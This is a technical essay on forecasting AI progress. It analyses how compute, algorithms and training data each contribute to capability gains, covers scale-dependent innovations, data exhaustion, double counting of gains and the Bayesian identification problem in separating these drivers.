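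A longer record of the same kind would not help much. Compute has grown faster than software for most of the period, so a non-zero ρ should bend the trend slightly, but a change in the pace of software progress would bend it too. A forecaster should give ρ a prior if compute might stall, but ordinary capability data will leave the posterior almost the same as the prior. Much of a forecast of a compute freeze would then depend on the forecaster's opinion about ρ. Leaving ρ out would not avoid this, because fixing it at 0 is a much more confident opinion.

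Compute can also limit software because researchers need it to run experiments to find better algorithms, which was the bottleneck Forethought had in mind. A shortage of compute could therefore reduce the benefit of existing software, slow the arrival of new software, or both. The ρ in the table describes only the first effect, and a model of research needs a separate parameter for the second.

### Gains that grow with compute

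Deliberately running the missing experiments is also difficult because, as Erdil pointed out, techniques for training large models often do worse than older methods at small scale. Such techniques are scale-dependent innovations, meaning that their value depends on the size of the training run. This is a more specific kind of interaction than the constant-elasticity formula describes.

The arithmetic takes a few lines. Suppose that under an old algorithm the reducible loss, the part above E, falls with compute as a × C^(−p). (The letter a is now just a constant of the fit.) Under a new algorithm it falls as b × C^(−q). A developer trains the new algorithm with compute C, and a rival wants to match the result with the old one. The rival needs an amount of compute C_old such that

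a × C_old^(−p) = b × C^(−q)

Solving for C_old gives (a/b)^(1/p) × C^(q/p). Dividing by C gives the compute-equivalent gain:

gain = (a/b)^(1/p) × C^(q/p − 1)

If the two exponents are equal, C drops out and the gain is the same at every scale, as multiplication requires. If q is larger than p, the gain grows with compute. Even when q/p is only 1.1, the gain is proportional to C^0.1, so it doubles with every thousandfold increase in compute (1000^0.1 is 2.0). An algorithm with a gain of 1 in a small test, meaning no improvement, would have a gain of 4× in a run a million times larger. If q is smaller than p, the gain shrinks as compute grows, and some researchers suspect this happens with filtering training data.

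Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested for this directly in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They took a Transformer of 3.6 million parameters, tiny by current standards, swapped its components one at a time for older or alternative versions, and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss. Moving the normalisation step, which keeps the numbers inside the network in a workable range, to its modern position reduced the compute needed by a factor of 1.87. A modern optimizer, the procedure that adjusts the parameters during training, reduced it by a factor of 1.67, and a newer way of encoding word order by a factor of 1.44. Changes to the learning-rate schedule reduced it by less than 5%.

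Multiplying the separate gains, including the gain from replacing an LSTM with a Transformer, predicts a total of 21.7×, but a direct comparison of the modern Transformer with the LSTM gave only 7.9×. This is probably because the components of a modern model suit one another, so an old component does more harm there than in the model it came from. The size of the gap is uncertain. For four of the changes, the predicted gain was 3.55×, while the measured gain was 1.33× when the team compared fitted curves and 2.7× when it compared individual training runs. Still, a forecaster who multiplies compute savings from a dozen papers will probably get too high a total.

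The experiments' total at this small scale is about 76×, even after adding generous estimates from other studies for better datasets, better tokenizers (the programs that split text into tokens) and mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each token. The estimate by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues is 22,000×, about 290 times as large.

Gundlach and colleagues looked for the missing factor in the effect of scale. They trained LSTMs and Transformers of increasing size, up to 29 million parameters, and fitted a power law to the reducible loss of each type:

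| Model | Exponent |
|---|---|
| LSTM | 0.067 |
| Transformer with early-style components | 0.089 |
| Modern Transformer | 0.093 |

The two Transformers have similar scaling exponents, so the component changes made since 2017 seem to give roughly the same benefit at any scale. The modern Transformer's advantage over the LSTM, however, grows with compute. The ratio of their exponents, 0.093 to 0.067, is 1.39, so by the formula each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the advantage by 2.4. Within the experiments, the advantage grew from 7.9× at a loss of 5.3 to 29× at a loss of 4.4.

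The other scale-dependent change is the Chinchilla recipe for dividing compute between parameters and tokens, whose benefit grows with scale even without a better exponent. The recipe and the older advice give similar models at the scale where researchers worked out the older advice. The results differ more in larger runs, where the older advice trains the model on too little text.

Gundlach and colleagues then extrapolated everything to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, their figure for a notable model's budget in 2023:

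| Source of gain | Multiplier | Share of log gain |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to Transformer | 352× | 72% |
| Chinchilla recipe | 3.7× | 16% |
| Everything else | 2.6× | 12% |
| Total | 3,360× | 100% |

The shares are calculated on a logarithmic scale because the gains multiply. The two scale-dependent changes make up 88% of the reconstructed total. That total still falls short of 22,000× by a factor of 6.5, and the shares don't account for this gap.

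### How far to trust the extrapolation

The largest Transformer in these experiments had 29 million parameters and was trained on 40 tokens per parameter, which is about 2 × 10^17 FLOP by the 6 × N × D rule. The 352× figure applies to a run some 65,000 times larger. Power laws for language models have held over ranges that wide, but the effect of a small error in an exponent grows over such a range. When Gundlach and colleagues changed the gap between the LSTM and Transformer exponents by 25% in each direction, keeping the fit unchanged at 10^16 FLOP, the total ranged from 485× to 35,860×.

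The fits are tight, with quoted errors of at most 0.001 on the exponents. The greater risk is that the LSTMs could be trained better. Researchers spent years learning how to scale Transformers and hardly any time on scaling LSTMs, so a careful search for better settings might find a steeper LSTM curve. The team did tune the learning rate separately for each type of model. It also tried two-layer LSTMs, which did worse, and left out the standard technique of dropout because LSTMs performed better without it. All the training text came in short sequences of 128 tokens, which could have made the gap look too small, because Transformers may have a larger advantage on longer passages.

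The headline figure also changed between versions of the paper. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, which draws on an earlier version, gives a total gain of 21,400× by 2025. The current version stops at 2023, but extending its implied rate to 2025 would give only about 9,000×. The same notes report that with compute held at 10^18 FLOP, the earlier version's total was just 155×, which would lengthen the doubling time from about 7 months to about 13. The current version's constants give nearly the same total, roughly 160×. This agreement is reassuring but unsurprising, since 10^18 FLOP is only a few times larger than the biggest experiments.

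Scale-dependence might be more common than the paper suggests. The paper treats the gain from mixture-of-experts as a constant 2×, a figure taken from the literature. Forethought cites two other studies in which the gain keeps growing with compute, but their estimates are hard to reconcile, at 7× for a run of 10^22 FLOP in one and 20× for a run of 10^20 FLOP in the other. Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, reached a similar conclusion about scale-dependence from a literature review and tests on a model with 165 million parameters. Three innovations that help at any scale were together worth about 3.5×, compared with 10× to 50× for the Transformer in large runs. Josephson therefore calls hardware and algorithms complements. But the tests used only one model size, and Josephson classified innovations as scale-dependent or not based partly on which models had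 adopted them.

There is some evidence on the other side. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues had looked for changing exponents in their historical data and found almost no sign of them. An equation in which all progress came from gradually improving exponents predicted about as badly as one with no progress, and giving Transformers their own exponents didn't improve on the preferred specification. They also estimated the Transformer's gain for a run of 10^22 FLOP at 6.6× (interval 3.2× to 28.2×), far below 352×.

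Part of the conflict probably comes from the form of their equation, which modeled the Transformer's gain as a fixed percentage cut in reducible loss and also included a yearly trend. Training runs grew every year, so if the Transformer's advantage grew with them, the yearly trend would have absorbed most of the increase and left little to be attributed to the Transformer itself. Controlled experiments avoid this problem because the researcher chooses the compute, so they are the better evidence that the Transformer's advantage grows with scale. Neither number is a reliable estimate of the size of that advantage at 10^22 FLOP.

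### The choice of baseline

Because some algorithmic gains grow with scale, the measured rate of software progress depends on the baseline algorithm. Suppose that laboratories stop inventing anything and only train the same type of mixture-of-experts Transformer with more compute each year. The gain over a dense Transformer, which uses the whole network for every token, stays at 2×, so software progress is zero by that measure. The gain over an LSTM grows by about 63% a year, as Gundlach and colleagues calculate, because an LSTM would need an increasing multiple of the compute to match each larger run. Both measurements are correct, but only the first reflects what laboratories are discovering.

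For a forecast, the danger is in counting growth in compute as software progress and then assuming that it will continue without the compute. Take the earlier example again, with compute growing fourfold a year and measured software progress of threefold. Suppose that the measurement uses an old baseline and that q/p is 1.33, the ratio of the early-style Transformer's exponent to the LSTM's. Growth in compute then accounts for a factor of 4^0.33, or 1.6, of the measured software progress, and new software for only 1.9. As long as compute keeps growing fourfold, this makes no difference, and effective compute grows 12-fold a year either way. A slowdown separates the two views:

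| Yearly growth in compute | Effective compute, if software multiplies | Effective compute, if gains depend on scale |
|---|---|---|
| 4× | 12× | 12× |
| 2× | 6× | 4.8× |
| None | 3× | 1.9× |

Halving compute's growth factor reduces the yearly advance, measured on a logarithmic scale, by 28% under multiplication and 37% under scale-dependence. With no growth in compute, the reductions are 56% and 74%.

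Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, argues that the distortion is small in the measurements that matter most. The question arose from forecasts in which AI systems rapidly improve their own software while the supply of compute hardly changes. If past software progress depended on growing compute, those forecasts extrapolate from a rate that is too high. Davidson accepts this point but thinks its importance depends on how a company measures its progress, and compares two methods using numbers invented for illustration.

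A company trains its 2025 model with 10^25 FLOP and its 2026 model, which has better algorithms, with 3 × 10^25 FLOP. The natural way to measure the algorithmic gain is at the 2026 scale, using the 2025 scaling curve to estimate how much compute the old algorithms would have needed to match the 2026 model. If they would have needed 10^26 FLOP, the gain is 10^26 / (3 × 10^25), or about 3×. The gain can also be measured at the 2025 scale, by training a smaller model with the 2026 algorithms and 10^25 FLOP and making the same comparison. If the old algorithms would have needed 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP to match this smaller model, the gain is 2.5×. This second figure is only modestly lower, and it is the right one to use if compute stays constant.

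The two figures are close because compute grew only threefold between the measurements. By the formula, the first method multiplies the true gain by the growth in compute raised to the power q/p − 1. Davidson's numbers imply a power of about 0.26, which is already strong scale-dependence. The change from the LSTM to the modern Transformer has a power of 0.39. Even for a change like that, a company that measured every three months while its compute grew threefold a year would overstate the gain by about 11%. The Transformer would then become the new baseline, and the overstatement would stop growing. The overstatement is not limited in this way in estimates that compare 2023 models with the algorithms of 2012.

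This answers the measurement problem well if companies do measure over short intervals. Davidson is guessing that they do, and asks them to publish the figures that would show whether they do. To interpret a claim that a laboratory's algorithms improve tenfold a year, a forecaster needs to know which baseline the laboratory used, how old it was, and how much compute had grown since then.

Short intervals don't show whether researchers would have found the new algorithms without the extra compute. An innovation that helps only in large runs looks worthless in small ones, so a laboratory with a fixed budget might test it and discard it. Josephson thinks this would slow discovery considerably, while granting that laboratories can learn a lot from experiments well below the size of their largest runs. Forethought also sees an argument in the other direction. If each increase in compute opens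 up a new set of useful algorithms, a freeze that began at a much larger scale than today's might leave researchers with many still to find. The past rate of progress at fixed compute could therefore be too high or too low an estimate for a freeze, so the forecast should have a wider range for software progress under a freeze than on the current trend.

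## Data as a driver of its own

Software progress comes from better data as well as better algorithms, and data is the hardest driver to define. Compute has a natural unit, the FLOP. Researchers can count text in tokens, but a token of spam counts as much as a token of a textbook. Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2022) note in *Will we run out of data?* that the field has no accepted measure of data quality. They call one dataset better than another if it produces a better model at a similar size. This definition is good enough for choosing a dataset, but it doesn't help to explain why models improved, because it defines better data as data that produces better models.

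### Four kinds of data progress

The simplest kind of data progress is more text, which raises D in the scaling law and raises compute along with it.

Better selection or cleaning of text raises neither. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) cites Nvidia runs that each trained a model with 8 billion parameters on a trillion tokens. Each run used about 4.8 × 10^22 FLOP, but the average score on ten tasks was 60.1, 57.0 or 53.2, depending on which of three datasets the model learned from. That spread is larger than the gain from the new architecture component that the paper tests. The best dataset includes rewritten web text, and the paper suggests why rewriting helps. In earlier experiments, a model often couldn't answer a question about a fact it had seen 100 times in the same words, but could after seeing the fact worded in different ways.

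Synthetic data is text that a model has written. In distillation, a "student" model learns from the output of a "teacher", which is usually larger. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of its teacher's ability with 40% fewer parameters and 3% of the training compute. Synthetic data has shown the most promise where a program can check the answers, as in mathematics, coding and games. Villalobos and colleagues found mixed evidence in other areas, and models trained repeatedly on model output can start to produce repetitive and unrealistic text.

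Reinforcement learning needs tasks rather than text, such as a problem with a checkable answer or a working copy of a website in which an agent can practise. More data of the same kind often doesn't help. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) distinguishes the quality of data from its coverage, meaning the range of skills it shows. A collection of finished financial models, however large, doesn't show how an analyst builds one. OpenAI has reportedly paid former investment bankers to demonstrate the process.

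The boundary between data and algorithms is debatable. In the discussion of *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, one reader argued that synthetic data belongs under algorithms, because better algorithms produce it. AlphaGo Zero learned Go by playing against itself, so its own algorithm produced its data. The reader added that reinforcement learning tasks would be worthless without the training method. When data and an algorithm are useless without each other, no measurement can determine how much of the joint gain belongs to each, so the forecaster has to choose a convention and apply it consistently.

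### When text runs short

By the refitted Chinchilla law, the best use of 100 times more compute is a model about ten times larger, trained on about ten times more text. If there is no more text, B/D^β stops shrinking and all the extra compute has to go into parameters:

| Compute, relative to Chinchilla | Loss if text grows too | Loss if text stays at 1.4 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 1× | 1.974 | 1.974 |
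| 10× | 1.921 | 1.929 |
| 100× | 1.886 | 1.909 |
| 1,000× | 1.863 | 1.900 |
| Unlimited | 1.817 | 1.892 |

Without more text, no amount of compute would bring the loss below 1.892, a level that a developer with enough text would reach with only about 60 times Chinchilla's compute. But after the first tenfold increase in compute, the shortage leaves the loss only 0.008 higher than it would be with enough text, so a forecaster watching the loss trend would notice the shortage late.

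Villalobos and colleagues estimated the text on the indexed web in 2024 at 510 trillion tokens (median), with a 95% interval from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion. They put Google's index at about 250 billion pages, with 7,000 bytes of plain text per page and 4 bytes per token, and allowed for uncertainty in each number. They judged that, after removing duplicates, developers could use between 10% and 40% of web text without much harm to the model. Training on the usable part several times multiplies its effective size by three to five, which gives an effective stock of about 400 trillion tokens.

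The largest datasets of 2024 held around 10 trillion tokens, and dataset size had been growing 2.4-fold a year. At that rate, a 40-fold increase takes a little over four years, so the paper's median date for using up the stock is 2028, with a range of 2026 to 2032. Developers who train on extra text to get small, cheap models would use it up about a year sooner. Text in a particular language can run short long before the whole web does. Stan (2026) reports in *China's new AI bottleneck isn't chips* that Chinese makes up 1.3% of web content. If its share of tokens is the same, the indexed web has under 7 trillion tokens of Chinese before any filtering.

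The factor of three to five for repetition came from research published in 2023. As *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026) summarises it, about four passes through the same text did almost no harm, useful gains continued to about 16 passes, and there were none after 40. Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, measured the effect more directly. For a model trained on U unique tokens and D tokens in total, they found U_eq, the amount of fresh text that would have given the same loss in one pass. The value of a repeated token is then

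η = (U_eq − U) / (D − U)

If a model trained for four passes on 100 billion tokens performs as well as one trained on 340 billion fresh tokens, its 300 billion repeated tokens were worth 240 billion fresh ones, so η is 0.8. In the experiments, a second pass was worth 0.87 to 1.02 times as much as fresh text. The average value of repeated tokens fell to half that of fresh tokens after four or five passes for models trained on up to 20 tokens per parameter, and after about ten passes for models trained on 300 tokens per parameter.

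Older formulas treat repetition as a discount on D, which implies that another pass can never do damage. Yet about a quarter of the repeated runs that Chai and Xiong could check finished with a worse loss than a single pass would have given. They got a much better fit by leaving D alone and adding a penalty to the scaling law:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β + G × z^p, with z = (R − 1) × N/U

R is the number of passes, and G and p are fitted constants. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) also finds that the damage grows faster than the number of repetitions and is worse for larger models and smaller collections of text.

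The penalty limits how much compute is useful. With 500 million unique tokens, the fitted law gives the lowest loss at 164 million parameters and 5.3 passes, which takes about 40 times the compute of the best single-pass run on that text. Beyond that point, larger models and more passes both increase the loss. These models had at most 361 million parameters, so the factor of 40 is an unreliable guide to frontier models, and better techniques can move the limit. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) restricted its models to 200 million tokens, combined the predictions of eight of them, and then distilled the group into one 300-million-parameter model that kept 83% of the improvement from combining them. The limits are also specific to pretraining. *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) finds that repeating examples works better than adding new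 ones when fine-tuning on long written-out reasoning.

Whether the data shortage already limits frontier models is a matter of informed opinion. Forethought thinks limited data quantity and quality are "already somewhat reducing" the gains from scaling pretraining, though it says this wasn't the focus of its work. In *A Stargate for Data*, willdepue writes that laboratories are entering a data-limited regime, with about 300 trillion useful public tokens in existence and hard reinforcement-learning tasks also running out. The essay doesn't derive the 300 trillion figure, so it only weakly supports the earlier estimate. However, the pretraining loss of OpenAI's models has fallen faster since early 2026. A data shortage could still be holding them back, but if so, other improvements have more than made up for it.

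### Is algorithmic progress mostly data progress?

Beren Millidge argues that, at least in recent years, most of what researchers call "algorithmic progress" is really better data. Epoch AI considers his argument the best anyone has made for this view. It rests on several premises of varying strength.

Millidge starts from the claim that the core algorithms have changed little. Qwen3, a Chinese model from 2025, has nearly the same architecture and training set-up as Meta's Llama 2 from 2023, but performs far better. In the Gundlach experiments, most component changes after the Transformer also gave small gains. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Steven Byrnes guesses that improvements to the learning algorithm since 2018, apart from the Transformer and the Chinchilla correction, total less than 10×. A critic replied with a long list of newer techniques that the experiments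 hadn't covered, including the Muon optimizer, which the critic valued at about 2×. One of the experimenters answered that these fell outside the period they studied, which ended in 2023. The premise is therefore sound up to 2023 but doubtful since. Magic's *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) describes a recipe that matches the base version of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a leading open model, with about 50 times fewer FLOP, and attributes the savings to algorithms.

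The next premise, that data has changed a great deal, is hard to deny. Developers have moved from raw web pages to filtered and synthetic text aimed at the skills they want, and they pay experts to write problems and solutions. Willdepue puts spending on outside data suppliers at about $7 billion a year, but we can't tell from spending how much compute the data saves.

Millidge's argument also requires that better data produce large gains at fixed compute. The Nvidia runs show that it can, although the 7-point difference in scores still has to be converted into a compute-equivalent gain. *pretraining progress is mostly data* describes a more direct test, close to one that Millidge had proposed. The test crosses model recipes from 2019 to 2025 with public datasets from the same years, and its results support Millidge's view. But the largest runs used 10^19 FLOP, so the test would probably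 have missed the benefits of innovations that help only at large scale.

Millidge's argument is weakest in moving from these facts to the published estimates of algorithmic progress. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues based their estimate of 2.7× a year on perplexity, measured on fixed collections of news and encyclopedia text. Training data full of mathematics problems and code should raise exam scores much more than it improves predictions of Wikipedia text, an objection Byrnes also makes. The argument therefore applies best to estimates based on benchmarks. Even for those, Epoch AI notes that some studies tried to exclude distilled models and synthetic data and still found very fast progress.

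Published estimates can also hide data's contribution by combining it with that of compute. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues attribute 60% to 95% of past gains to compute and training data together, and 5% to 40% to new algorithms. They used Shapley values, which credit each factor with its average contribution across every order in which the factors could be added. "Training data" in that result means the quantity of text, while Millidge is mainly talking about its quality, so both can be right.

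A comparison from Epoch AI helps to limit how much software progress can be credited to data. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so software progress of 10× a year would imply a million-fold gain between them. If algorithms supplied 10×, data and the effects of scale would have to supply the other 100,000×. No measured effect of data is close to that large. More likely, software progress was slower than 10× a year for much of the period.

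### The 600-fold fall in the cost of GPT-2

Byrnes tests these ideas on a concrete case. OpenAI trained GPT-2 in 2019 on 32 of Google's TPU chips for a week, at a cost of about $43,000. Nanochat, a small open project, now matches it on CORE, a set of reasoning and knowledge tests, after three hours on eight Nvidia H100 chips, for $73. The cost has fallen about 600-fold in seven years. Byrnes suggests this rough split:

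| Source | Factor | Share of log gain |
|---|---|---|
| Cheaper hardware | 6× | 28% |
| Better learning algorithms | 5× | 25% |
| Optimizations (getting more from given chips) | 2.5× | 14% |
| Better data | 8× | 33% |

The hardware figure follows from a 30% yearly improvement in FLOP per dollar. The others are, as Byrnes says, guesses that multiply to the right total. The table is still useful because it separates cost from compute. Cheaper chips and most optimizations let a developer buy more FLOP, whereas software progress reduces the FLOP needed. Algorithms and data together give 40×, or 1.7× a year, and data accounts for a little over half of that on a log scale.

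Gundlach and colleagues did not test the effect of data in their experiments. In an early version of their paper, they accounted for all but a factor of about 3 of the 22,000× gain, and listed better-selected data as one possible source of the rest, along with better tokenizers and many smaller innovations. If data explained that whole factor, it would have contributed about 11% a year over the 11 years they cover, compared with 35% a year for Byrnes's 8×. The current version leaves a factor of 6.5 unexplained, which would give 19% a year. Gundlach and colleagues also measure loss, while Byrnes measures test scores. GPT-2 learned from pages linked on Reddit, and nanochat learns from FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational text that should help more on a knowledge test than in predicting ordinary prose. FineWeb-Edu also gave the lowest score of the three datasets in the Nvidia runs, so 8×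 may understate what the best current data can do. A forecast of the ECI should use a figure closer to Byrnes's, and a forecast of pretraining loss should use a lower one.

### Counting each gain once

A forecaster who multiplies growth in compute by growth in software can easily count the same gain twice.

Synthetic data is one example. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) tests training on paraphrases but leaves the FLOP used to write them out of training compute, because a developer can generate them separately. Writing a token takes about two operations per parameter, so the paraphrasing model, with 1.7 billion parameters, uses about 3.4 × 10^9 FLOP per token. The largest model in the study, with 600 million parameters, uses 3.6 × 10^9 FLOP to train on a token once. Generating a token therefore takes nearly as much compute as training the largest model on it once, and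 about 40 times as much as training the smallest. Reusing the paraphrases spreads that compute over many runs. But if the forecaster's compute trend already includes generation, also counting the resulting gain as software progress would count it twice.

The same thing happens with a teacher's compute. DistilBERT's 3% is a 33-fold efficiency gain only if the compute used to train the teacher is left out. With the teacher included, the first student takes 103% of the original's compute, so nothing is saved. A company that copies a model someone else has already trained does save compute, so distillation matters a lot in forecasting how fast followers catch up. It matters less at the frontier, where there is usually no stronger teacher, though Epoch AI thinks there is some chance that OpenAI's o3 was partly distilled from GPT-4.5.

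Improvements in chip utilisation, the share of a chip's peak speed that a training run achieves, are easy to count twice, as both hardware and software progress. Byrnes imagines a company that runs its chips at 60% utilisation and then buys more. The larger cluster is harder to coordinate, so utilisation falls to 40% until engineers work it back up to 60%. If the company doubled its chips, its training compute has doubled, but counting the recovery as a separate 1.5× software gain would make the increase look threefold. A critic of Byrnes's essay collected utilisation figures for large runs from 2019 to 2025. They range from 30% to 55% with no steady climb, so this work has mostly kept utilisation from falling. Gains from lower-precision arithmetic can also be counted twice when a new chip's higher peak speed already includes them.

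In all of these cases, the forecast should count every operation spent on producing the model as compute, including a fair share of the compute used for the teacher and any generated data. If performance improves while that total stays fixed, the gain belongs to data if changing only the dataset or the tasks produces it, and to algorithms if changing only the training code does. If the gain needs both changes, the forecast should count it once, as joint software progress.

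| Item | Where it goes |
|---|---|
| More tokens | Compute, through 6 × N × D |
| Cleaner or better-chosen text | Data |
| Synthetic text | Generation under compute, any remaining gain under data |
| Distillation | Share of teacher under compute, any remaining gain under data |
| Higher chip utilisation | Compute |
| New reinforcement-learning tasks | Data |
| New reinforcement-learning method | Algorithms |
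| Gain that needs the new tasks and the new method | Joint software progress, once |

Few published estimates follow this rule, so a forecaster has to check what each one counted before combining it with a compute trend.

### A prior for the data trend

The prior should start with the yearly gain from better data at fixed total compute. Byrnes's split gives about 1.35×. The gains that Gundlach and colleagues left unexplained would give 1.1× to 1.2× if they all came from data. If data supplied half, on a log scale, of Epoch AI's guess of 10× a year, the gain would be 3.2×. A prior for a benchmark forecast could reasonably have its median near 1.5× and leave some probability above 3×. The forecast has to subtract data's share from the total for software progress to avoid counting it twice.

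The forecast needs a separate limit on data quantity, with a distribution as wide as the range of estimates of the data stock. The 400 trillion tokens already include repetition, so a forecaster who models repeated passes separately should start from the unique text instead. The limit should also slow progress gradually, as the scaling law with a repetition penalty does, rather than stop it abruptly on a fixed date when data "runs out".

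Training data may become harder to improve once it is as good as the best humans can make. Forethought points out that filtering web text and hiring experts both extract skill that people already have. Beyond that point, AI systems will have to construct better data themselves, which takes more thought and compute. Forethought expects this to cause one slowdown but not stop progress. It also notes that data in many areas has already been getting close to that level. If progress in those areas hasn't slowed, the effect is probably small. A forecaster could represent this as a chance that the yearly gain from data drops by, say, a third at some uncertain date.

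Data growth also depends on compute, because stronger models write better training data and generating it takes chips. A simple way to include this is

yearly gain from data = H × G^κ

where G is the yearly growth factor of compute, H is the gain that would continue without it, and κ sets the strength of the link. Suppose data gives 1.5× a year while compute grows fourfold, and κ is 0.15. Then H is about 1.22. If compute growth slows to twofold, the gain from data falls to 1.35×, and if compute stops growing, it falls to 1.22×. The value of κ has to come from judgement for now, but setting it to zero is a judgement too. A simulation that draws data growth and compute growth independently will include too many futures in which compute stalls and data carries on as before. The link through money makes this worse, since investors who stop paying for chips will probably stop paying for experts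 as well.

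## Why a capability trend does not show what each driver contributed

Priors like the ones for data progress matter more because the record of capability mostly can't correct them. First, the record may not determine how strongly each driver affects capability, which is an identification problem. Second, the drivers interact, so even if a forecaster knew those effects exactly, there would be several reasonable ways to divide the credit for past progress, and they would give different shares.

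### One trend, two unknowns

Suppose that capability depends on training compute and on software, and that software improves steadily:

capability = constant + k × ln(compute) + m × time

Here k is the gain in capability when compute rises by a factor of e (about 2.7), and m is the yearly gain from software at fixed compute. Raising ln(compute) by m/k would also add m to capability, so a year of software progress is equivalent to multiplying compute by e^(m/k).

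Now suppose that ln(compute) rises in a straight line at a rate of c a year. Substituting that into the equation gives

capability = constant + (kc + m) × time

The record is a straight line, and its slope fixes only the sum kc + m. Any value of k fits the record equally well if m is adjusted to keep that sum the same.

On the scale that Ho and colleagues built from benchmarks, the frontier gains 0.55 units a year. If compute grows fourfold a year, c is ln 4, or 1.386, and all of these combinations produce the same trend:

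| k | Yearly gain from compute (kc) | Yearly gain from software (m) | Software progress, e^(m/k) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.38 | 24× |
| 0.168 | 0.23 | 0.32 | 6.6× |
| 0.20 | 0.28 | 0.27 | 3.9× |
| 0.22 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 3.0× |
| 0.397 | 0.55 | 0 | 1× |

The five rows also give the same forecast as long as compute keeps growing fourfold. If compute stopped growing, the first row would give a gain of 0.38 units a year and the last row would give no gain.

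Most of those values of k come from real estimates. When Ho and colleagues fitted this equation by ordinary least squares, they got an m of 0.37 and software progress of about 20× a year, which implies a k of about 0.12. When they fitted capability to compute alone, they got a k of 0.22, and software progress among the most capable models was 2.7× a year. Their preferred method estimates k from families of Llama models that share a training recipe. The average k was 0.168, which gives about 6× a year, but individual families ranged from 0.12 to 0.20.

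The 95% interval is 7× to 40× for the first estimate and 1.1× to 6.5× for the second. The intervals don't overlap, even though both come from the same collection of models. Both account for the limited number of models, but not for error in the method's estimate of k. The second method almost certainly overestimates k, as Ho and colleagues point out. Later models have both more compute and better software, so a fit that includes only compute attributes some of software's effect to compute. If compute had followed a perfectly straight line, the fit would attribute all of it to compute, as in the last row of the table.

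Estimates like these treat software's contribution as a residual, the growth left after subtracting the effect of compute. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) compares this to the Solow residual, the part of economic growth not explained by increases in labour and capital. Any error in the other terms carries over into the residual. If k is too low by 0.05, the estimate of m will be too high by about 0.07, which is more than a tenth of the frontier's yearly progress.

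### When the drivers almost move together

Real training budgets don't follow a perfectly straight line, so unlimited data of this kind could in principle determine k. The question is how much data it would take. If r is the correlation between ln(compute) and the date, then compared with a dataset in which the two are unrelated, the variance of the estimated k is larger by a factor of

1 / (1 − r²)

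At a correlation of 0.9, the variance inflation factor is 1/0.19, or about 5. At 0.99 it is about 50, so the standard error is about seven times larger than with uncorrelated data, and a forecaster would need roughly 50 times as many models to get the same precision. The sum kc + m avoids this problem because an error in k comes with an opposite error in m. A study can therefore give a narrow interval for total progress and a very wide one for software progress.

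A forecaster can lower the correlation by including small models and models from less advanced laboratories as well as record-setting ones. But the estimate of k then depends on models that used unusually little or much compute for their date, and those models may be unusual in other ways.

Bends in the compute trend are only of limited help in separating the effects of compute and software. Suppose that compute growth doubled one year and capability began to rise faster. Under the equation's assumption that software improves at a constant rate, the speedup would be attributed to compute. But if software progress could also have sped up that year, the bend no longer determines k. In a more flexible equation, with a separate software level for each year, k could be estimated only from differences between models released in the same year.

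### What the prior decides

Bayes' rule doesn't solve this problem. Any two rows of the table above predict the same trend, so every observation has the same likelihood under both. Bayes' rule therefore multiplies their prior probabilities by the same number, which leaves the odds between them unchanged.

Suppose a forecaster expects compute to add 0.25 units a year, with a standard deviation of 0.10, and software to add 0.25, with a standard deviation of 0.20. Both priors are bell curves, and they are independent. The measured trend is 0.55, and its 95% interval implies a standard deviation of about 0.056. The beliefs then change as follows:

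| | Compute (kc) | Software (m) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior | 0.25 ± 0.10 | 0.25 ± 0.20 | 0.50 ± 0.22 |
| After the present data | 0.26 ± 0.09 | 0.29 ± 0.10 | 0.55 ± 0.05 |
| After unlimited data | 0.26 ± 0.09 | 0.29 ± 0.09 | 0.55 ± 0 |

Unlimited data of this kind would remove all the uncertainty about the total but hardly any of the remaining uncertainty about compute's contribution. The present data already provide nearly all the information that such a record can give about how that total divides among the drivers.

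A colleague might expect the same total but think that compute adds 0.40 and software 0.10, with the same standard deviations as before. With unlimited data, the colleague's estimates would become 0.41 and 0.14. The two would then agree exactly on the trend, but their estimates of how fast capability would rise if compute stopped growing would still differ by a factor of two.

*Revising Beliefs in Nonidentified Models* (Poirier, 1998) showed that a Bayesian can always analyse a nonidentified model by putting a proper prior (one whose probabilities add up to one) on every parameter, but that there is "no Bayesian free lunch". For some quantities, the prior and posterior are identical. For the first forecaster, one such quantity is four times compute's yearly gain minus software's, which stays at 0.75 ± 0.45 even after unlimited data.

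The data did reduce the uncertainty about software, from 0.20 to 0.09. The forecaster was much less sure about software than about compute, and so attributed most of any surprise in the total to software. Florens and Simoni (2021), in *Revisiting identification concepts in Bayesian analysis*, show more generally that data can inform an unidentified parameter indirectly, through its link in the prior with a parameter that the data do identify. The reliability of this indirect learning depends on the prior that supplies the link.

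Gustafson (2011), in *Bayesian Inference in Partially Identified Models*, describes how the distribution of the identified part shrinks to a single point with unlimited data. Everything else keeps its prior distribution conditional on that point. The data can still limit the range of possible answers. For example, if neither compute nor software ever reduces capability, compute's yearly gain must be between 0 and 0.55. The prior then determines which values within that range are more likely.

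Gustafson also asked whether it is better to report that distribution or only the range. One test case was a medical trial in which some patients refuse the treatment and others take it whichever group they are in. Even an infinitely large trial wouldn't show how the refusers would have responded to treatment. In simulations, a Bayesian who knew only the range put about 9% more probability density on the true answer than someone who spread belief evenly over it. Using everything else in the data added only another 2.4%. However, Gustafson drew the true answers from the same prior that the Bayesian used. A forecaster benefits if the prior reflects actual knowledge, such as experimental results, but a prior based on a guess could easily do worse than the even spread.

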